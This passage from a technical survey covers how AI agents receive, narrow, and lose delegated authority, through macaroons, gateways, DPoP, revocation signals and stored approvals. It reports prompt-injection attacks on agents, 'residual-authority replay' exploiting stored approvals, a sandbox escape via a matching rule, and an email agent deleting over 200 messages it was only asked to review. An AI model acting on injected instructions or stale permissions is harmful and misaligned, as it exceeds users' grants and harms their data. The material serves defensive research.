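With token exchange, an agent depends on the authorization server to issue a narrower token. A macaroon lets the agent narrow the credential itself. It is a token with a list of restrictions, called caveats, and a cryptographic tag that covers all of them. The service that will accept it keeps a secret key $K$ and computes the tag in steps:

$$\sigma_0 = \text{HMAC}(K,\ \text{id}), \qquad \sigma_i = \text{HMAC}(\sigma_{i-1},\ c_i)$$

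HMAC is a function that combines a key and a message into a short code, or tag, from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. The first tag covers the macaroon's identifier. Each new caveat $c_i$ is the message for the next tag, and the previous tag is the key. The holder receives only the identifier, the caveats and the latest tag. That is enough to add another caveat, but removing the last one would require the tag before it, which the holder doesn't have.

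For Alice's task, the file service issues a macaroon with the caveats "payroll folder only" and "before 11:00". The assistant adds "October spreadsheet only" and "before 10:20", computes the new tag and gives the result to the totals agent. When the totals agent presents it, the service recomputes the tags from $K$, compares the last one with the tag it received and checks that all four caveats hold. The totals agent could add "before 12:00", but this would not extend its access because the 10:20 caveat still applies.

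This is attenuation, the narrowing of a grant when one party passes it to another. The cryptography prevents anyone from removing a restriction but doesn't require anyone to add one, so the assistant could pass on its original macaroon unchanged. Surapani and colleagues add that a caveat works only if the service can interpret it. A file server with no record of Carol's summary can't interpret "For Carol's summary only".

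Something also has to choose the caveats. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that selects permissions by how closely their meaning matches the task and then issues macaroons. If the selection is too broad, the macaroon grants unneeded permissions, but sub-agents further down the chain can't add more.

### Recording a chain and narrowing it

Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that recording a delegation chain does not narrow the authority passed along it. The nested `act` fields can show that authority passed from Alice to the assistant and then to the totals agent, even if the totals agent received everything the assistant had. Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain, narrows the scope automatically at each step. Every tool call has to pass through a gateway outside the model, which holds a signed record of the session's authority.

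A scope in this system has four parts: resources $R$, action types $A$, data classifications $D$ and forbidden combinations of actions $X$. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the scope that fits the second agent's role:

$$R' = R_{\text{giver}} \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X' = X_{\text{giver}} \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

The primes mark the new agent's scope, and $A$ and $D$ follow the same rule as $R$. The new agent therefore gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, and every prohibition that appears in either. For the totals agent, the calculation could run as follows:

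| | Assistant's scope | Totals agent's role | Scope after delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Payroll folder, Carol's address | Payroll folder, sales folder | Payroll folder |
| Actions | Read, send internally | Read, write | Read |
| Data | Internal, payroll | Payroll, public | Payroll |
| Forbidden combinations | Read, then send externally | Read, then delete | Both |

The totals agent loses its usual write permission because the assistant had none to pass on, and it can't send mail because its role doesn't include sending. Neither agent performs the calculation, so an instruction hidden in a spreadsheet can't alter it. Muruaga proves that the resources an agent can reach never increase from one step to the next. The proof relies on the intersections and on a budget that each agent inherits partly used. The resources can stay the same, so how much access a sub-agent loses depends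 on how narrowly its role is defined.

An agent may have good reason to read confidential files and to send external mail, but doing both in one session can leak the files. Separate permissions don't prevent this, so the gateway keeps a history of action types and rejects any call that would complete a forbidden combination.

Muruaga evaluated the system on 3,154 instances, some of which share underlying tasks. In 99 delegation scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, it admitted the 23 valid requests and rejected the 76 invalid ones. Another 1,054 cases came from InjecAgent, a public benchmark of injected tool calls. The test was designed so that every attack would succeed without the gateway. With the gateway, none of the 544 data-stealing attacks succeeded, but 60.4 per cent of the 510 direct-harm attacks did, because one permitted action was enough to cause the harm. When Muruaga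 removed a single forbidden pair from the policy, 39.9 per cent of the data-stealing attacks succeeded.

Another test simulated an attacker who already controlled the model by inserting the attack call after the agent's first legitimate call in 609 pairings of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. Without protection, attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the domain and attack. With protection, none succeeded in any of the four domains. The success rate fell from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent for destructive actions and from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent for manipulation. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the legitimate task, such as creating a calendar event.

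The protection also blocked useful work. Across 949 pairings, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway denied every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. In a matched comparison, Progent, an existing system that checks tool calls against written policies, also blocked every attack and completed slightly more tasks.

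These results are better evidence for checking combinations and declared intent than for narrowing at each step, because the public benchmarks mainly tested those checks. The evidence for narrowing comes from the proof and from 99 scenarios that Muruaga wrote. The gateway also let through an attack that read data in one session and sent it in another, because its history of actions resets each session. If the assistant stored Alice's salaries in a note and Bob's session sent that note elsewhere, the gateway would have no record connecting the two actions.

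Ibrahim and Li also move delegation out of the fixed token. In their framework, each delegation is a condition that the authorization system evaluates when a request arrives, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware". An employee could let an agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the company network. The system would apply the chain of conditions at every check, whereas a token issued inside the network could still work after the agent had left it. The drawback is that the service has to consult the authorization system, which needs accurate information about the agent's circumstances.

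### Making a stolen token useless

Proof of possession ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a copy of the token can't be used without the key. The current method for OAuth is described in RFC 9449, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). In DPoP, the authorization server binds the token to the client's public key, and the client sends a short proof signed with the matching private key with each request.

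If someone copies the assistant's token from an error log but doesn't have the private key, they can't sign a valid proof, so the file service rejects their request. Spring's *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens*, documentation for a Java framework, presents this protection as the mechanism's main purpose. The protection fails if the log also contains the private key, so the software has to store the key separately and keep it out of logs.

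But an attacker may not need to steal anything. If text in a spreadsheet causes the model to send the salaries to a stranger, the assistant's own software will sign the request with the correct key. Surapani and colleagues note that proof of possession does not show that the model chose a tool for an authorized purpose.

A credential broker keeps the secret from the agent, as MiniScope does with a user's real credentials. Zhou and Zhang describe another design, SUDP, which ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation. In SUDP, a separate program called the custodian holds the credential, checks the grant and performs the matching operation.

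To send Alice's mail, the model would produce a request containing the summary and Carol's address. The broker would compare the request with the grant, attach the mail credential, call the mail service and return a confirmation. The model's context would contain the request and the confirmation but not the credential, so injected text couldn't make the model reveal the credential, and a transcript or memory note couldn't carry it into Bob's session.

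When the broker fetches a spreadsheet for the assistant, the salaries in it still enter the context, as they would with any other tool call. To avoid becoming a confused deputy, the broker has to choose between Alice's and Bob's credentials according to whose session made the request, and to check the operation as well as the session token.

### How much damage fits inside a lifetime

Expiry limits the time a thief has, but not what the thief does with it. Suppose a token lasts for time $L$ and theft is equally likely at any moment in that period. A thief who steals it at time $t$ has $L-t$ left, so the average is:

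$$\frac{1}{L}\int_0^L (L-t)\,dt = \frac{L}{2}$$

On average, the thief can therefore use the credential for half its lifetime. The table shows this time for three credentials and how many calls fit into it at ten calls a second.

| Credential | Average time left after theft | Calls at ten a second |
|---|---:|---:|
| 15-minute token | 7.5 minutes | 4,500 |
| Alice's one-hour token | 30 minutes | 18,000 |
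| 90-day key | 45 days | 38,880,000 |

Replacing the 90-day key with the 15-minute token cuts the average exposure by a factor of 8,640. But 4,500 calls may be enough to copy a whole folder or send thousands of messages, so a short-lived token also needs a use limit. With Alice's limit of one message, a thief could send at most one message, or none if the assistant had already sent the summary. The service or a broker has to keep the count, because a count stored in one copy of the token would not include uses of another copy.

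A use limit helps less with reads, because one call might download the October spreadsheet and Alice allowed any number of reads. Proof of possession or a broker protects that file better than a shorter lifetime, because either can stop the thief's first call.

The arithmetic depends on the assumption of equal likelihood. It understates the advantage of expiry if someone finds a token in a log the next day, when both short-lived tokens have expired but a new 90-day key has 89 days left. An intruder who stays on the assistant's machine can take each new token as it arrives, so a 15-minute lifetime offers little protection until somebody removes the intruder. A stolen refresh token has a similar effect if the authorization server accepts it from anyone.

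### Lifetimes that depend on trust

A system can also vary the lifetime according to which agent receives the credential. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, describe one in which a user gives an agent access to a website and specifies its trust level. Each level has two validity periods:

| Trust level | Absolute validity | Relative validity |
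|---|---:|---:|
| High | 1 day | 2 hours |
| Medium | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| Low | 6 hours | 5 minutes |

Absolute validity sets the deadline for gaining access. Relative validity starts at the first access and limits how long the agent can work before authenticating again. If Alice delegates access to a low-trust agent at 10:00 and it first logs in at 10:30, it can work until 10:35 before authenticating again. It can't gain access after 16:00, even if it has never logged in.

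The absolute period keeps an unused credential from staying valid indefinitely, and the relative period limits how long a login lasts. With only a five-minute absolute limit, an agent that had to wait for a website to become available could lose access before it started.

The credential in this system is a session key, which the authorization service issues once to each authorized agent. To log in, the agent combines the key with a random number from the website and sends the website the resulting code and the key's identifier. The website gets the key from the authorization service to check the code, so the agent never sends the key itself.

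Kim and Kim give these periods as examples, which don't establish that two hours is safe for a trusted agent. Trust in an agent is also a poor guide to the sensitivity of its task. Alice's assistant might qualify for the high trust level, but that level's two hours would exceed the one hour she allowed. A system that uses trust levels should treat each level's period as an upper limit and apply the user's grant when it ends sooner.

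### What the standards require

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), revised on 28 July, keeps authorization optional. Implementations that support authorization over HTTP should follow its rules. Those that exchange data directly with a program on the same machine should instead take credentials from their environment, where an agent with command-line access may be able to read them.

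When an HTTP implementation supports authorization, the client must identify the intended MCP server in its token request, and the server must confirm that the token was issued for it. The server must not accept or forward tokens meant for other services. If an MCP server for payroll files needs to call a separate archive, it can't forward the token it received from the assistant. These rules reduce the risk of a confused deputy, but restricting the assistant to Alice's folder requires a suitable scope or another control.

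The rules for additional permissions work against narrowing. If the assistant has `files:read` and then needs `mail:send`, the server can reject the call and name the missing scope. The client then requests a new token with both its earlier scopes and the missing one, to keep the permissions it needs for other operations. Starting with few scopes reduces early exposure, but the client's token can gain scopes throughout the session. In Muruaga's system and Silverlock's architecture, authority can only shrink after the task or session begins.

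Under the July revision, a client also can't reuse its own credentials with a different authorization server and has to register again if the server changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, adds that clients must now check the issuer's identity when a response includes it. This check helps prevent a client from sending one server's authorization code to another, but it doesn't affect how long Alice's permission lasts.

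MCP builds on OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. Token exchange, Rich Authorization Requests and DPoP are finished specifications, but a company can use OAuth without adopting any of them. Work on recording chains of agents is less settled. *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), an IETF draft, notes that token exchange has no standard way to preserve and validate the chain across several exchanges. Services should treat the earlier actors in a nested `act` field as information only and not use them to decide access. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up posted to a mailing list, argues that someone with several genuine tokens could combine entries from them into a false chain unless each step has its own signature.

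*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six formats for these chains. They differ in how many earlier actors a service can see and whether it can verify them cryptographically. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors across several kinds of token and to distinguish agents from other actors. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, which the IETF has not approved as standards. The first expires on 17 December 2026 and the second on 1 November 2026. A verified chain would give investigators better evidence of who passed authority to the totals agent, but narrowing that authority would still require a separate rule.

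In its 2026 post on agent identity, NIST warned against static keys but set no requirements. A company that follows this advice still has to decide how long a token lasts, which operations it permits and which service enforces the limits.

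## Ending authority early, and what revocation cannot undo

At 10:04 Alice learns that Carol is leaving the company and cancels the job. The assistant's token would have expired automatically at eleven, because the file service compares the expiry time with its own clock. Revocation, which means withdrawing a grant before it expires, takes more work. Notice of the revocation has to reach every service that accepts the token, because the token hasn't changed.

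*Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol proposal, points out that a token's signature and expiry time don't show whether anyone has revoked it. To find out, the service needs either a live answer from the issuer or a recent enough signed status record. How recent the record must be depends partly on the transaction's risk, so a payment might need a fresher record than a routine lookup.

### How long a cancelled token keeps working

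A service that checks tokens locally receives no updates from the issuer about a token after it is issued. If the assistant gets a 15-minute token at 10:00 and Alice cancels it one second later, the file service will still accept it until 10:15. Unless the authorization server also cancels the refresh token, the assistant can use it to get a replacement and keep its access after 10:15.

The service can instead ask the issuer whether the token is still valid. To avoid asking at every call, it may reuse each answer for, say, 30 seconds. If it asks at 10:04:00 and Alice cancels at 10:04:01, it goes on accepting the token until 10:04:30. The table gives the longest delay for each method and the number of calls an agent could make in that time at ten a second, assuming the issuer records the cancellation at once.

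| How the service checks | Longest delay | Calls at ten a second |
|---|---:|---:|
| Locally, one-hour token | 60 minutes | 36,000 |
| Locally, 15-minute token | 15 minutes | 9,000 |
| With the issuer, answers kept for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 300 |

Checking with the issuer at every call removes nearly all the delay in revocation, but it adds a network trip to each call and makes the service depend on the issuer being available. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes this tradeoff as acceptable in most cases. It also discusses tokens that last about five minutes, which need no lookup but make agents stop regularly to renew them.

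The delay matters more for agents than for people because agents work faster. If an agent makes $v$ calls a second and a service can keep accepting a cancelled token for $L$ seconds, the agent can make up to $vL$ unauthorized calls. In 15 minutes, a person who opens one file a minute could open about 15 files, while an agent that opens 10 a second could open 9,000. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) therefore favours limits on use, and warns that an analysis that treats revocation as instant will underestimate the damage because it leaves out the time between sending the revocation notice and receiving an acknowledgement.

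### Sending the news to services

An issuer can also notify services when something changes. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines a common way for one system, the transmitter, to send signed security events to another, the receiver. Its companion, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines the events. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops identity standards, approved the final versions of both in September 2025.

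When Alice cancels, the company's login system could send the file service an event like this one, with names and times simplified:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "file-service",
  "iat": "10:04:02",
  "sub_id": { "user": "alice", "session": "payroll-summary" },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": "10:04:00",
      "initiating_entity": "user"
    }
  }
}
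```

The `event_timestamp` field gives the time of the revocation, and `iat` gives the time the transmitter issued the event, so an investigator can measure the delay between the two. The event applies to sessions that match both the user and the session in `sub_id`. Other CAEP events report a changed token claim, a changed credential, a device that no longer complies with company policy, or a change in the risk level of a user or device. The transmitter can push events to the receiver, or the receiver can poll for them.

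Support varies between products. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features and describes uses for three events, including session revocation, but a product can comply without supporting all these uses. A company therefore has to check that its file and mail services act on the event it plans to send.

A service can also receive an event without acting on it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with eight gateways, programs that check an agent's tool calls before passing them on. Two receivers each passed revocations to four of the gateways. In each of 30 rounds, the researchers logged a user out, which sent real CAEP events to both receivers, and then made 225 calls that the gateways should have refused. When every link worked, the gateways refused all the calls. The researchers then blocked the link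 between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the event, but its gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, and each call wrote a file or a database row. A second run on separately built machines gave the same counts.

The failure rate of about half follows from how the researchers divided the calls, so it doesn't estimate how often such faults happen. The experiment does show why an acknowledgement is weak evidence. The records up to the point of storage are identical whether or not the gateways received the revocation, so no rule that relies only on those records can distinguish the two cases. Liu, Yu and Zhang propose treating a revocation as complete only when every known gateway has confirmed it and a separate check of the files and databases has found no forbidden change during a stated period. Polling for missed events would not have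 repaired this fault, because the transmitter had already marked the event as delivered.

They also ran an agent that chose its own calls, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, and revoked its access after its first call. In 20 runs with normal delivery, the agent made 31 further calls, and the gateways refused them all. In 20 runs with the fault, it made 344 further calls, which all went through and caused 145 changes. The agent completed only 4 of the experiment's 60 tasks correctly, so these runs show what a stale permission lets an agent attempt but don't measure how well agents normally work.

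### What a cancellation can still stop

Even when news of the revocation arrives immediately, what Alice can prevent depends on how much of the payroll job the assistant has already done. Zhou and Zhang make this point about agents in general. The payroll job has four stages.

| When Alice cancels | What revocation stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant reads the folder | Every read | Nothing from this job |
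| After it reads the folder | Further reads, and the mail | Salaries in the context and in any notes |
| After it submits the mail | A second message | The submitted message, unless the mail service can cancel it |
| After Carol receives the mail | Any later call | Carol's copy |

After delivery, the company can ask Carol to delete the message, but withdrawing the assistant's access has no effect on her copy.

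The third stage is the easiest to misjudge. Suppose the assistant has scheduled the mail for 10:25. At 10:20 Alice cancels the task, the server revokes the token, and the assistant's program exits. If the mail service checked the token only when it accepted the job, the message still goes out at 10:25. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a similar example with a queued message and a reservation, and concludes that a cancelled task, a revoked token and a stopped program do not together prove that the old authority will have no further effects.

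The protocol has three parts. A central ledger retires the current version of the user's authority, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service then installs a fence, a check at the last point before an effect, that rejects work relying on the retired version. Finally, the services account for everything they accepted before installing their fences, including messages in transit between them. This last part is necessary because a message can be missed if the sender correctly reports an empty outgoing queue just before sending it and the receiver correctly reports an empty incoming queue just before it arrives. The protocol reports the old authority's status as finished, still active or impossible to determine, and never counts a timeout as finished.

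Zhu and Wang tested 17 scripted cases, and all produced the expected outcome. A scheduled effect still went through in two cases that used cancellation alone and in one that retired the authority without a fence. The fence stopped the effect in the other four such cases, including one where the system restarted and one with an outdated process. The tests used no outside provider, so they check the protocol's logic but not whether real mail services could support it. If a service offers no fence, expiry, status query or final receipt, the result remains undetermined. The protocol also cannot reverse an effect that occurred before the fence.

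### Two agents and one purchase

A valid credential can also permit too much because of what another agent has already done. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Together they can buy two items without either exceeding its own limit.

A shared counter doesn't fix this if the agents check it and update it in separate steps:

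1. Agent A reads the counter and finds one purchase left.
2. Agent B reads the counter and also finds one left.
3. Agent A buys an item and sets the counter to zero.
4. Agent B buys an item and sets the counter to zero.

The remedy is to check and reserve in one indivisible step. When agent A asks to buy, the database confirms that a purchase is left and assigns it to A before it handles any other request. Agent B's request then finds nothing available. If $u$ is the number of purchases made and $r$ the number reserved, the database maintains

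$$u + r \leq 1$$

at all times. When A's purchase succeeds, the reservation becomes a use. If the shop confirms that the purchase failed, the database releases the reservation and B can try.

The same arrangement would enforce Alice's limit of one message if the assistant used two sub-agents to write to Carol. Every route to the mail service has to go through the reservation, because an agent with another way of sending mail could ignore the counter.

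### Requests with an unknown outcome

Suppose agent A places its order and the connection times out. The order may never have reached the shop, the shop may have rejected it, or the shop may have accepted it and the reply was lost. If the system releases the reservation, B could buy a second item. If the system keeps the reservation indefinitely, the user may never get one. Revoking A's permission blocks another attempt but doesn't settle whether the original order went through.

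Ordinary software handles this by giving the order an identifier and using the same one for every retry. A shop that has already processed the identifier recognizes the repeat and doesn't charge again. This makes a retry safe, but Zhou and Zhang note that the shop may prevent the duplicate without reporting whether the original order succeeded. A person or program still has to query the shop before the system can release the reservation or count it as used.

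Duplicate detection depends on recognizing a retry as the same request. A conventional program resends the order unchanged, but an agent may make a new plan after a timeout. It might choose a different model of the item, split the order in two or go to another shop. Zhou and Zhang point out that the new attempt may then lack the old identifier, and a second shop would have no record of the first order.

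Software outside the model can reduce this problem by attaching the identifier to the permitted purchase instead of to the agent's wording of the order. The reservation stays in place until the first shop answers, and the software refuses any other purchase under the same permission, whichever shop or tool the agent picks. This works only if the software can tell that the new call is another attempt at the same purchase. Blocking every payment until the outcome is known is easier than interpreting the agent's intentions, but it also holds up unrelated payments.

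### Revoking one link in a delegation graph

When agents delegate to other agents, revoking one permission raises the question of who else should lose access. Suppose Alice's assistant and the finance director's nightly audit agent have both allowed the totals agent to read the October spreadsheet. The totals agent has in turn allowed a checking agent at an outside accounting firm to read it. Alice then withdraws the assistant's delegation to the totals agent.

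Cutting off the totals agent and everything below it would disrupt the audit, which still has valid authority. If there were no audit, both agents should lose access, but a revocation confined to the company's own systems would miss the checking agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct result as

$$T(e, G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

Here $G$ is the graph of delegations, $e$ is the withdrawn delegation, and $\text{reach}(G)$ is the set of agents connected to an original source of authority. $T$ contains the agents that lose that connection when $e$ is withdrawn. In the example, $T$ is empty because the totals agent and the checking agent are still connected through the audit.

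A system needs to calculate the effect of simultaneous withdrawals together. If Alice and the finance director both withdraw, removing either link alone disconnects neither agent, so a system that handled the two requests separately could leave both agents with access. In about 21 per cent of 39,991 sets of withdrawals in random graphs, combining the separate results missed at least one agent that should have lost access.

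The main test used 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. Among 1,960 single withdrawals, a rule that cut off everything below the withdrawn link was correct in 35.7 per cent of cases. A rule confined to one organization was correct in 49 per cent and missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the right answer included an agent in another organization. VERA was correct every time, but its own definition set the correct answer, so this result shows only that the software applies the definition correctly. The workflows were also controlled examples, so they don't show how often real systems share agents in this way.

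The definition assumes that any one valid path is enough. It would be wrong for a payment that needs two managers' approval, since losing either approval should block it. VERA also assumes that organizations don't sign conflicting records. It leaves the delivery of revocations to another system, so the delays described earlier still apply.

Because the audit still permits the totals agent to read the spreadsheet, the agent could go on working on Alice's cancelled summary. It would then be using the finance director's authority for Alice's job. Zhu and Wang address this by recording which source of authority supports each piece of work. Work under the withdrawn authority can continue only if the system moves it to another source that is sufficient by itself. Alice's summary has no such source, so the agent should drop it and continue the audit.

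### Authority that depends on current evidence

In the cases so far, somebody decides to withdraw a permission. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that also reduces authority when the evidence supporting it no longer applies. For example, a company might let a trading agent place orders by itself because tests showed it performed well in calm markets. If the market becomes turbulent, the test results are still accurate but no longer fit the conditions. The system could then lower the agent's trading limit, require human approval or restrict the agent to making recommendations, even though neither the agent nor the company's policy has changed.

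Each change in authority gets a new number, called an epoch. In Shajari's example, the system approves an order under epoch 41 and places it in a queue. Before a worker program submits the order, new evidence lowers the trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. A worker that checks the epoch rejects the order instead of submitting it on the original approval, and the order then needs a new decision under the lower limit. The check has to happen where the order takes effect, because an order can become outdated after an earlier check.

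Silverlock's ratchet never restores a permission during a task, but Shajari's system can raise authority again when better evidence arrives, up to a ceiling set by the user or company. Restoring authority lets useful work resume, but it also gives an attacker a reason to forge reassuring evidence. Shajari evaluated the system with scripted tests in one domain, trading, using a simulated broker, and presents them as evidence that the implementation follows its rules, not that it prevents harmful behaviour. Each company still has to decide which evidence should reduce authority.

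### Work left half done

The strongest reason to hesitate before revoking an agent's authority is that stopping the agent can also cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving 200 employees from an old payroll system to a new one. For each person, it deletes the old record and then creates the new one. If its authority is revoked between those two steps, that employee is in neither system and may not be paid. The other records are split between the two systems, so everyone's pay may be disrupted.

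Faults in the revocation system can have the same effect. If a gateway loses contact with the issuer, it can refuse all calls, which stops authorized agents during every outage, or keep accepting them, which lets revoked agents continue. Liu, Yu and Zhang do not recommend one policy for every case, but for high-impact work they suggest pausing new calls until the gateways confirm the revocation, checking each call with the issuer, or ending only the affected parts of the task.

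Task design can make interruption less damaging. The agent can save checkpoints, which are records of completed steps that let a later run resume without repeating them. In the payroll move, a checkpoint would show which employees the agent has already transferred. The task can also include safe stopping points, when the data are consistent, such as between one employee and the next. If the agent also created each new record before deleting the old one, an interruption between the two steps would leave a duplicate, which staff can fix more easily than a missing record.

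A compensating action reverses a completed step, as a refund reverses a purchase. Zhou and Zhang note that no later action can undo an unauthorized disclosure. Compensating actions also require authority. An agent that has lost all access to the payroll systems can't restore the record it deleted, so a company that relies on compensation has to reserve a narrow permission for it in advance. If the agent might be compromised, a separate program should hold that permission.

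How quickly to cut access depends on why somebody is revoking it. If Alice has simply changed her plans, a payroll migration can safely finish the current employee's record, as long as there is a deadline. If she suspects that an attacker controls the agent, a grace period gives the attacker more time, and leaving a record broken may do less harm. The summary for Carol needs no grace period in either case, because stopping it leaves at most an unfinished draft.

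The evidence doesn't settle how often revocation leaves work half done, because the tests count calls that went through or agents that lost access, not unfinished work. A company can estimate the effect on its own tasks by interrupting each one at every step in a test environment and checking the state of the data.

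## Approvals and remembered permissions that outlast their occasion

An old permission can take effect in two ways after every token has expired. The agent's software may have stored Alice's approval as a rule, which it applies to later actions without asking her. Or a memory note may record that she allows something, and the model may take the note as true. Correcting or deleting one does not affect the other.

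### What "always allow" stores

Coding agents often ask before they run a command, and many offer an option to stop asking. *When Consent Outlives Context* traces what the software does with that answer. Its researchers looked for two kinds of place in an agent's code. An approval source is where a user's decision creates or changes a stored permission. An authorization point is where the software consults the stored permissions to decide whether to run an action or ask first. Their analysis works backwards from the authorization point:

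1. Trace every value that affects the decision.
2. If a value comes from a saved file, find the code that wrote the file and continue from there. This step connects today's decision to last week's approval.
3. Label the details of the approved action, such as its tool, command, arguments, project and session, and see which of them reach the file. A detail that the software drops before saving can't limit later use.
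4. Check the result on the agent's own permission engine. Create an approval in the normal way, try actions that differ from it in one detail, and repeat the test in later tasks and sessions to find out how long the approval lasts.

Of the eight agents examined, Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode save an approval as a rule that can allow later actions. Cline and Continue keep approvals as configuration settings, OpenHands limits an approval to one conversation, and Aider's stored rule is a refusal.

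Suppose Alice asks one of the first four agents to add up a spreadsheet. The agent asks to run `python3 total.py`, and she clicks "always allow". She probably means to allow only this script, for this job. The table shows the result of applying each agent's matching rule to her click.

| Agent | What the rule matches | What else it could allow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | The exact command, in the same project | The same command after someone has edited `total.py` |
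| Codex | The first words of the command | The same script with extra arguments, in any project |
| Gemini CLI | The program's name | Any Python script |
| Goose | The tool's name | Any shell command, including one that deletes files |

Codex's rules can be broader than the table suggests. One in the study contains only the word `python3`. Codex saves the rules in a file that all the user's projects share, and it doesn't record the task, the project or the reason for the approval. In a contained test, a matching rule led Codex to run the command outside its sandbox, where it could write a file that the sandbox would have blocked. The researchers tested these steps separately and don't count them as a complete attack. They disclosed the issue to the vendor before publication and report no reply.

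To measure how quickly such permissions build up, they calculated

$$\text{CHE}(h) = \Pr[M(G_h, a) = \text{allow} \mid M(G_0, a) \neq \text{allow}]$$

Here $G_h$ is the set of permissions stored after $h$ ordinary tasks, and $M$ is the software's decision about an action $a$. The result is the share of actions that would need approval on a fresh installation but run without it after $h$ tasks. For Goose, this share reached 100 per cent after one task. For Gemini CLI, it was 12 per cent after one task, 44 per cent after two and 84 per cent after 64. Codex and OpenCode reached only 12 and 11 per cent after 64 tasks.

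### Using an old approval in a new attack

The study calls exploiting these leftover permissions "residual-authority replay". An attacker waits for the user to approve something useful to the attack, or steers harmless tasks to prompt that approval, and then plants an instruction that needs the same permission.

One experiment used 508 attack cases from AgentDojo and six models. Before each attack, the researchers gave the agent a history of up to 64 harmless tasks, chosen without checking whether the resulting permissions would help the attacker. They then split the attack's success rate into three factors:

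$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{no prompt} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{no prompt})$$

For GPT-4.1 after 64 tasks, the attack success rate was 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687, or about 28 per cent. With no history, the model attempted the harmful action nearly as often (0.368, compared with 0.408), but the software stopped every attempt with an approval prompt, so no attack succeeded. The history had changed the software's stored permissions but had little effect on the model's behaviour. After 64 tasks, attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (35.1 per cent) and never against Claude Sonnet 5, which attempted only one harmful action at each history length.

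Narrower approval rules made attacks much less successful. When an approval covered every use of a tool, attacks on the four most affected models succeeded in 11.4 to 35.1 per cent of cases. When it covered only the exact resource, such as the same mail recipient, they succeeded in 1.2 to 3.9 per cent. The attacks that still succeeded used a resource that the user had approved for a different task. Discarding all approvals between tasks reduced the success rate to zero, but the user then has to approve legitimate actions again in each new task.

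Another experiment ran Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose on 55 cases from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In each case, the approved action stayed the same but something it depended on changed. In one, Goose received permanent approval to use the shell while running a script, and the researchers then added a line to the script that created a harmless marker file. Without the stored approval, Goose asked for permission again, the test software refused, and no marker appeared. With it, Goose didn't ask, and the marker appeared in all five repetitions. Across the three agents, stored approvals raised the attack success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points.

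Both experiments count every new approval prompt as a refusal, which assumes that users never approve an attack by mistake. With real users, the gain from asking again instead of relying on stored approvals would be smaller.

The study proposes that software save the facts an approval depended on and ask again when they change. For Alice's script, it could save a fingerprint of the file's contents along with the command, so an edited `total.py` would need a new approval. Nobody has yet worked out which facts are enough for the many kinds of tools agents use.

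### A permission that loses its deadline

An agent can remember a permission without any stored rule. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a failure in which an agent's own memory creates authority that nobody gave, and the agent then acts on it. "Endogenous" means that the error arises inside the system, without an attacker. The paper cites a February 2026 incident in which an email agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting, because the software had compacted the agent's context. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

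The same thing could happen to Alice's permission:

- At 10:00 she tells the assistant that it may read the payroll folder until eleven and send Carol one summary.
- At 10:25 it sends the summary.
- Afterwards, a model condenses the conversation into a note: "Alice allows the assistant to read the payroll folder and send Carol payroll summaries."
- A month later, Carol asks the assistant for the new figures. It retrieves the note, which appears to cover her request, and calls the file and mail services.

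The note looks like a fair summary, but it omits the deadline and the one-message limit. If the services require a current token issued under Alice's grant, the calls fail. But if the assistant has a service account that can open the folder, or still holds a working refresh token, Carol gets a second summary that Alice never allowed. Anyone who checked the assistant's reasoning would find that it had followed its records.

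Cerruti and colleagues separate the writing of the false permission from its use. False authority forms when

$$A(S, a) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad A_M(M, a) = 1$$

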